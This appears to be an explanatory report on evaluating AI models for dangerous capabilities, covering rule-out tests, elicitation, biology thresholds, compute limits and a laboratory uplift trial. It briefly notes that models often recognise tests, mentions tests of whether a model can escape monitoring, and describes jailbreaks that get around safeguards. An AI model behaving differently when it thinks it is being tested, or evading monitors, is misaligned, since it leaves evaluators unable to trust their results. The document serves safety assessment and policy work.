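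A comparison with work inside AI companies suggests that the differences can still be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on how the company's researchers use coding agents, and Google has released similar data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizons expected from METR's tests at an 80% success rate. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

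The exact ratios depend on a chain of estimates, and the companies' records may include tasks that nobody could have completed. Employees also know their projects well, whereas the people METR timed had little background on each task. But even if Naam's ratios were ten times too high, there would still be a three- or fourfold difference between two kinds of technical work. Some harmful tasks resemble METR's tests, with a clear goal and a quick check, and others resemble the messier work inside a company. An overall score could overstate a model's ability at the messier tasks.

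### How far an overall score narrows the range

A rough calculation shows how well an overall score can predict a dangerous skill that nobody has tested. If two measurements have a correlation of r, knowing one shrinks the standard deviation of the other to √(1 − r²) of its original size. If the dangerous skill correlates with a known score as closely as benchmarks in different categories correlate with each other (r = 0.68), the range of likely values shrinks to 73% of its original width. An overall score combines many benchmarks and should predict better than any single one, but even a correlation of 0.85 would leave 53% of the range.

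For the newest models, the range may shrink even less. Epoch AI points out that correlations are higher when the data cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. In an extreme case, release date might account for 70% of the variation in scores on each of two tests, with the rest specific to each test. The correlation between the two tests would then be 0.7 across all models but zero among models released on the same day, so for those models a score on one test wouldn't help predict the score on the other.

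An overall score is therefore useful for distinguishing a 2023 model from a 2026 one, but much less useful for identifying which of today's leading models is best at a particular dangerous skill. It becomes more useful when earlier models have taken a test of that skill. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's overall score into an expected score on that benchmark. An assessor with hacking results for enough earlier models could fit a similar curve for hacking, and a new model that scored far above it would be much better at hacking than its overall score suggested.

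A low overall score gives some reassurance about a general chatbot, but less about a specialised system. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field. A model built only to design proteins, for example, would fail most tests of maths and programming, but that would be no reason to skip testing it on biology.

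## Testing for a dangerous ability and reading a failed test

A specialised model with a poor overall score may still be able to help someone build a weapon, so developers and government institutes also test for dangerous abilities directly. A pass is usually easy to interpret, but a failure is harder. The model may lack the ability, or it may not have had the tools or time it needed, or the test may have had little to do with the harm.

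### From a harm to a decision

Assessors first name a harm and the people who might cause it, such as someone with basic scientific training making a known biological weapon. They then need a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, says some developers set these thresholds in advance in published safety frameworks. Doing so makes the thresholds harder to change once a new model is waiting for release, although developers do revise their frameworks.

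Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

Other developers draw similar lines. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, and as "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels", with alert thresholds meant to warn developers before a model reaches one. Developers who sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for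 general-purpose AI commit to assessing four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They set their own acceptable level for each risk.

Assessors can't ask people to make a real weapon, so they use proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Questions with an answer key are the cheapest. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more realistic test, in which novices attempt a simulation of an attack's core steps, some with the model and some without it. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the uplift. When the threshold concerns experts, assessors compare the model with experts or ask them to judge its work. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview with automated tests, probing by experts, and trials in which people worked on virology protocols or a catastrophic scenario.

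Even a clean result can be hard to turn into a decision. Suppose 4% of novices complete a simulation using internet search, and 12% complete it when they also have the model. The model triples the success rate, but 88% still fail with it. A threshold of "meaningful help" doesn't specify which number matters more. And if each group had 25 people, the percentages would represent one person and three people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

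### Why failing an easier task proves little

A rule-out test is meant to show that a system lacks a dangerous ability because it fails a task thought to be easier than the dangerous one or necessary for it. Easier tasks tend to be cheaper and safer to set, but "easier" nearly always means easier for people, so a test based on them assumes that what is easier for people is also easier for the system.

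The invented results below show where it goes wrong. Task 4 is the dangerous one, and the assessor uses task 2 as a stand-in.

| Task, from easiest to hardest for people | Beginner | Graduate | Specialist | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The people who can do a given task can also do every easier one. The sociologist Louis Guttman studied tests with this property in the 1940s. On such a test, anyone who fails task 2 will also fail task 4. The AI model fails task 2 but passes task 4, so an evaluator who applied the same reasoning to it would wrongly conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability.

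The table also shows that passing task 4 doesn't mean the model can do every task above it. If the harm requires tasks 2 and 4, the specialist could cause it alone, but the model could not.

The shortcut fails more often the more a model's difficulties differ from people's. For the 2023 version of ChatGPT on school maths problems, the two differed completely. An assessor who saw it fail an easy problem and concluded that it would fail all the hard ones would have been wrong about roughly 80% of the hard ones.

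Assessors could also order tasks by how earlier models did on them. If no model has ever passed task 4 without passing task 2, a failure at task 2 is evidence that a model would also fail task 4, regardless of how people judge the two tasks. This seems a clear improvement, but the order is based on earlier models, and a new model may not follow it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was far better at planning than its overall level suggested.

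### Ability and test results

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, their knowledge of the language, from their performance, what they say when they may be tired or distracted. The same distinction applies to AI. A test records a model's performance, but an assessor wants to know about its competence, because someone else may later get the model to do more than the testers did.

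Elicitation is the effort to close that gap. Testers can give the model better instructions, more attempts, more time or useful software. They can also use a copy with less safety training, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Anthropic used such a "helpful-only" copy to test how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

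*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of its work. A test of an agent therefore tests both parts, and a failure caused by the harness, such as losing a file, can be mistaken for a failure of the model.

Weak elicitation undermines a negative result much more than a positive one. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a certain ability, and that a model without the ability always fails the test.

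| | Careful elicitation | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model with the ability passes | 95% | 40% |
| Chance that the model has the ability, if it passes | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that the model has the ability, if it fails | 5% | 38% |

A pass is conclusive in both columns. A failure is fairly reassuring in the first column, but the assessor learns little from one in the second. Running the weak test ten more times may not help, because any missing tool will be missing each time.

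This worry came up over Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, looked at an automated test that involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, since a million tokens cost $50 and a scientist in the field earns about $150 to $250 an hour. (At those prices, two to three hours of a scientist's time cost $300 to $750, so the ratio could be higher still.)

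The reviewers said the test may have been adequate, and recommended that Anthropic show how the score changes as the model gets more computing power. If the score levels off well before the limit, more computing power probably wouldn't have helped. If the score is still climbing at the limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Testers can't try every prompt and every harness, so they have to decide when to stop elicitation. Under the EU code, they should at least match the effort that a realistic attacker could make. That is a sensible target, but it keeps rising for months after a model's release as people find better ways to use the model. Models also often identify a situation as a possible test, which is another reason to be wary of a result that shows no dangerous ability.

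### Failures that do count

A failed test is still good evidence against a harm if the harm requires the step the model failed, the testers made a serious effort to elicit the ability, and no person or tool available to the attacker could supply that step instead.

Each condition can fail on its own. A step may look necessary because the assessor has thought of only one way to cause the harm. If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding by one route and a 50% chance by another, it will look harmless in a test of the first route alone. Physical steps often fail the last condition, since the person using the model can do them.

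Whether a person can supply a skill the model lacks depends on the person, so the same weakness can rule out one threshold but not another. According to the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts, but Anthropic still treated the model as having reached CB-1, where the goal is a known weapon and the person needs less original judgement.

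This argument is much better than "it fails something easy", because Anthropic identified what a team without a top specialist would be missing and looked for that in the model. The argument doesn't cover a team that already has the specialist and wants to work faster.

The wording of the threshold therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic has changed it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model meets the threshold only if it could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a change of substance.

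The change in wording looks more significant to anyone interpreting a failed test. A team with expert support can make up for a model's poor scientific judgement, so under the older wording that weakness would not have been very reassuring, but under the newer wording it is close to decisive. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but its *System Card* (2026) for the model also warned that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A reader who hears only that a model is below CB-2 could easily miss this risk.

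### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for four models in a row between June and November 2026.

| Model | Date | CB-2 crossed? | Anthropic's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | No | Much less clear than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Held with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | No | Several disqualifying weaknesses had not improved |
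| Mythos 5.2 | November | No | Strong on literature and computation, poor at judging novelty |

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence for the last of these. Participants spent up to 16 hours using Mythos 5.2 on one of two tasks, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and experts graded their reports. In the bacteriophage task, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the other task. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5.

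Both sets of figures are people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison group would give. If the estimates are right, the model reduced three weeks' work to sixteen hours, or two working days.

However, the reports were poor plans. No report from Mythos 5.2 or its predecessors has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model had become much faster at producing reports, but it still could not tell which ideas were worth a report. Anthropic found that it cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and overrated small variations on existing work.

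Some of the shortfall may have come from the teams' serious operational problems, which Anthropic traced to particular products and to the use of tools, and said were not necessarily due to the model's ability. These were problems of performance rather than competence, and a patient attacker with better software might avoid them. A smoother interface probably wouldn't have fixed the poor judgement, but we can't tell from the trial how much it would have helped.

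Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2. The improvement was modest, and he thinks it unlikely to have taken the model over that threshold. But he objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers go up with each model, and then makes a judgement without having said which numbers would have changed it. He expects a sudden jump in capability someday, when someone finds a way around the failures that now limit these models, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

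He has a good point. If weak judgement is the bottleneck that keeps a model below CB-2, fixing it could cause a sudden jump that the small gains on other measures would not predict. Mowshowitz's "someone" does not have to work at Anthropic. A user could build a harness that checks a model's ideas for novelty, and the company's verdict would then apply to a weaker system than the one in use.

The verdict also applies only to the model Anthropic tested. By November the company was using a stronger one internally. That model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index doesn't measure biology, so the higher score is not evidence that the internal model had crossed CB-2. But it does show that a new model may need its own verdict soon after the last one is tested.

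### When developers can't rule it out

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model would help them, so the decision was a precaution that reversed the usual burden of proof.

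Other developers soon did the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. It also describes AI capabilities as jagged and warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will perform in the real world.

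The gap between test results and practical ability can mislead in either direction. A model may answer biology exam questions correctly but be of little use in a laboratory, or it may fail aיpoorly designed test but succeed at the same task with a determined user. A finding that testers "could not rule out" a dangerous ability therefore reflects the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the model. It is a mistake to read the phrase as meaning that the model can help a novice build a weapon, or to dismiss it as mere legal caution.

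Tests that models still fail are becoming scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how researchers kept writing harder benchmarks to keep showing what models couldn't do, and how models were exhausting these too by early 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts, for example, that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure.

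As the automated tests run out, the decision depends more on a few people's opinions. Outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but pointed out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. They also criticised Anthropic for not having outsiders check the biological assessment, although METR and others check the assessments of other risks. Expert judgement is probably the best available evidence on whether a plan is feasible, but with only three experts, one unusually strict grader could change the outcome.

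Anthropic has responded partly by changing how it judges risk. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, explains that the company's February 2026 policy put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, with regular reports covering all its models. This suits a jagged system better, since the decision no longer depends on one failed test. It also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because no single number could prove an overall judgement wrong.

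Developers no longer wait for a clear verdict before adding safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections against both known and new weapons with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. The post proposes keeping the two thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. This would partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint. If feasibility scores of 3 out of 10 are part of the reason for rating a model below CB-2, a developer could say in advance what it would do at a score of 5. But the levels would have to track each weakness separately, not an average.

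### Training compute as a stand-in

This testing is slow and can't begin until a model exists. Lawmakers have therefore looked for a simpler sign of danger, usually training compute, which is the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk.

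In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed this to better algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also describes how better algorithms, data and training methods let a model reach a given ability with less computation. If the compute needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a fixed compute limit would cover fewer dangerous models over time.

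In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶. If so, the limit would still apply to them. Kaplan nevertheless thinks a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding the limit. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for producing training data.

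Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that this could affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower limit would cover more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and better algorithms would eventually make it less effective too.

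OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values it as a research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning. The figures that 机器之心 reports from his article support his objection.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
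|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so a Claude figure can't be compared with an OpenAI one. Among OpenAI's models, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Reinforcement learning also made Kimi K3 a far better hacker, and a limit based on pretraining would presumably have missed that too.

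Kaplan has two further objections. A developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, since customers don't buy a model for its loss. And a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be riskier. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would check the results. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which measure regulators adopt, but his argument about reinforcement learning is based on figures from both companies.

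Treating a model as safe because it was trained with little compute is also a rule-out test, and it has the usual weakness of assuming that dangerous ability appears only after a certain amount of general ability. Specialised models are the clearest exception. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for models in general but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The lower threshold is a thousandth of the general one and far below any limit that Anthropic or the two states have proposed.

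## Biology: expert test scores and a laboratory trial

Biology offers an unusually good check on how well people judge an uneven AI system, because specialists made numerical forecasts that researchers could later compare with results. In a 2025 survey, experts and forecasters expected AI to take until after 2030 to match top virologists at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025. Later that year, another group of forecasters expected AI to more than double the share of beginners who could complete a series of laboratory tasks. When beginners tried the tasks, those with AI were no more likely to complete the series than those without it.

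### Troubleshooting questions in virology

Experiments with viruses often go wrong for reasons that textbooks don't explain, and virologists learn to diagnose the problems through years of practice. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, measures how well a model can diagnose them. Virologists wrote its 322 questions, which combine text with laboratory images. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

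The virologists who sat the test answered questions in their own specialities and could search the web. They averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8%. According to METR (2026), o3 did better than 94% of these experts.

The experts' low average partly reflects the strict marking. If every question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the virologist would get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). A model would reach 44% by judging each statement correctly 85% of the time. o3 did outperform the experts, but its lead may have been smaller than "twice the score of the experts" suggests.

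SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's latest flagship model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable across its biology benchmarks, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. Once a model is well ahead of the experts on troubleshooting questions, a few more points are little evidence of what it could help someone do in a laboratory.

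### When experts expected AI to catch up

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The institute asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%. It then described 13 abilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the estimate. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

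*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the same survey, reports that the median respondent did not expect such a match until after 2030. SecureBio and the institute then compared o3 with a group of top-performing virologists and found that it already matched them. The match came within months of the forecast, at least five years earlier than the median respondent had expected.

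The experts' two risk figures also suggest that they thought an early match was unlikely. A person's overall risk estimate should average the risk with a match and the risk without one, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5% with a match and 0.3% overall must therefore think a match has at most a 20% chance of happening, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This inference is weaker for the experts as a group, because their figures are medians, which don't have to fit together the way one person's estimates should.

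By the same reasoning, an expert who learned of o3's result should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. The institute's next survey shows no sign of such an increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey took place months after o3's result, since the institute first heard of the trial being forecast in August 2025. The median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

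The two surveys had different mixes of people, and some in the later one may not have known about o3. Others may have decided that the test meant less than it had seemed to. A person who can beat leading virologists at troubleshooting has almost certainly spent years doing experiments and can carry them out. Experts who imagined an AI reaching that level may have imagined it having a virologist's other abilities too. But o3 reached it without any hands-on lab experience, so its score was much weaker evidence of practical ability than the same score from a person would be.

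The 2025 survey also covered safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if two protections were also in place. AI companies would have to prevent jailbreaking, which means using tricks to get around a model's restrictions, and the law would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thus thought that a dangerous ability in a model could leave the risk almost unchanged if other steps toward causing harm became harder.

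### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 to find out whether AI helps beginners with practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

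Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the experiments or human guidance. They had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the researchers kept them separate and used nothing dangerous.

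Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five with just the internet (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help a little on single tasks. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), though it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

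Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to pool results from all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring accurately with pipettes and quantifying RNA. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the evidence is consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. They estimate the chance that AI helps at all at about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more tentative than the comparison they had registered in advance.

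People with AI also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The result still suggests that AI helped beginners get started, even when they didn't finish.

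### What so few successes can show

Only nine of the 153 people in the trial succeeded, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. On those assumptions, 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of a significant result.

The real completion rates were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, completion would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, but Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting this. If AI had tripled the odds, completion would have been about 17.5%, and the chance of detecting the change 73%. Five people in the internet group finished, so 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant under the test the researchers used.

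So "no significant difference" doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If 27% of the AI group had finished, as forecasters expected, about 21 people would have succeeded instead of four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports some confidence that there was no large effect, and signs of a modest one. It also notes that the researchers deliberately made conditions very difficult for beginners.

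### Why the forecasts were too high

Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts before anyone knew the results. The table gives the median forecast for completing all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, even though they knew the most about the work. Much of their error came from overestimating how well beginners would do without AI, since they expected nearly a third to succeed with the internet alone. Perhaps people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how hard it was to learn. This result is rather noisy, though, because there were only 17 virologists.

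The order changes if we look only at how much each group expected AI to help. The medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2 for superforecasters, 2.25 for all 77 people, and 1.33 for virologists, whose figure is close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The virologists may have misjudged beginners but been fairly realistic about chatbots. A forecast that is far too high therefore doesn't necessarily show that the forecaster overrated AI.

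After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates in case a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median then rose to 0.7%. The forecasters thus thought a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk. The risk may have risen less than the success rate partly because "human-caused" outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which have little to do with beginners using chatbots.

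### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

A model that outscores virologists on a test but barely helps beginners must lack something the beginners also lack. Many people first guessed that this was tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a job and find hard to put into words. For example, a chatbot can explain how to keep a sample sterile, but it can't stop a beginner's sleeve from touching the rim of the bottle.

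Participants' opinions partly supported this view. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how a movement should look. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans point to another cause. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. Anyone with the sequences can do this at a computer, so AI should have been good at it.

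Rodriguez and colleagues recounted how many people in the AI group had chosen the right materials, based on what each person used in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Since only 12 of them made the right products, the original count made it look as if most had failed at the lab work.

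| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Made the right products | 12 | 41% |

Fewer than half of the participants who requested materials ended up with a plan that could have worked. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

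Bad planning and poor lab skills held the group back about equally. Twelve of the 60 people finished the task. If all 60 had followed a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded in the lab, about 25 would have finished. With the same advice but perfect lab work, 29 would have finished.

The figure of 25 is probably too high. It assumes that people who followed a bad plan were as good at lab work as those who followed a workable one, and careful people were probably better at both getting a workable plan and carrying it out. Some bad plans may also have come from participants misreading good advice or leaving out information the model needed. But even if the true figure were only 18 or 20, better advice would have made a noticeable difference.

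Tacit knowledge also doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern across tasks. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells look healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and AI seemed to help most on this task. The DNA task, whose crucial decision needs no manual skill, was the only one of the five on which the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. An assessor who assumed that AI would help with thinking but not with manual work would have predicted the opposite pattern.

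Lack of hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed, even though they had weeks to practise and unlimited attempts.

### Getting a good answer out of the model

The trial's results may differ from those of the Virology Capabilities Test partly because the beginners had to write their own questions. An expert writes a test question in the right technical terms and includes the facts needed to answer it, whereas a beginner has to notice what has gone wrong, decide which details matter and recognise a bad answer. The people with AI in the trial had all received four hours of training in using AI models, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

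Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners can do very well with AI when all the work happens on a computer. On several benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, beginners with AI outperformed both experts and beginners with only the internet. Unlike beginners working on well-defined benchmark problems, the people in Active Site's laboratory first had to work out what their problem was.

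According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made in the trial, and they handle badly written questions much better. This is good evidence that one of the two obstacles has shrunk, but not that more beginners would now finish, because the study assessed the models' advice without anyone carrying it out. The models' improvement also means that the trial's result is already a poor guide to current models.

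### Routine laboratory judgement

Newer benchmarks test models on ordinary laboratory work as well as on difficult questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. The benchmark has 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw results from a wet lab, where people work with physical samples rather than doing biology on a computer. OpenAI says it built the benchmark because others rely on charts and images selected for publication, whereas everyday results include failed experiments, unclear pictures and conflicting measurements.

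The Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技 adds that OpenAI took the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme design company. The material includes microscope images, instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies on plates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

A laboratory would expect a new technician to read a blurry photograph of a plate correctly. A beginner at home has no technician to ask, but with a model that could do this reliably, they could find out the same day that a step had failed. Progress on these basic tasks may matter more for judging uplift than another gain on questions that most virologists already get wrong.

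Current models are also better at interpreting a result than at deciding what to do about it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the unpublished records of laboratories. An agent receives everything the scientists knew at some point in a project and has to commit to the next step. Its choice is graded against what the laboratory decided, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Both understood the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right experiment to run next.

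A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the models had the knowledge they needed but had failed to use it. An expert could easily supply such a hint but a beginner could not, so the same model may be far more useful to the expert. The scores may also understate the models' ability a little, because a good scientist could reasonably have chosen a different experiment from the one the laboratory ran.

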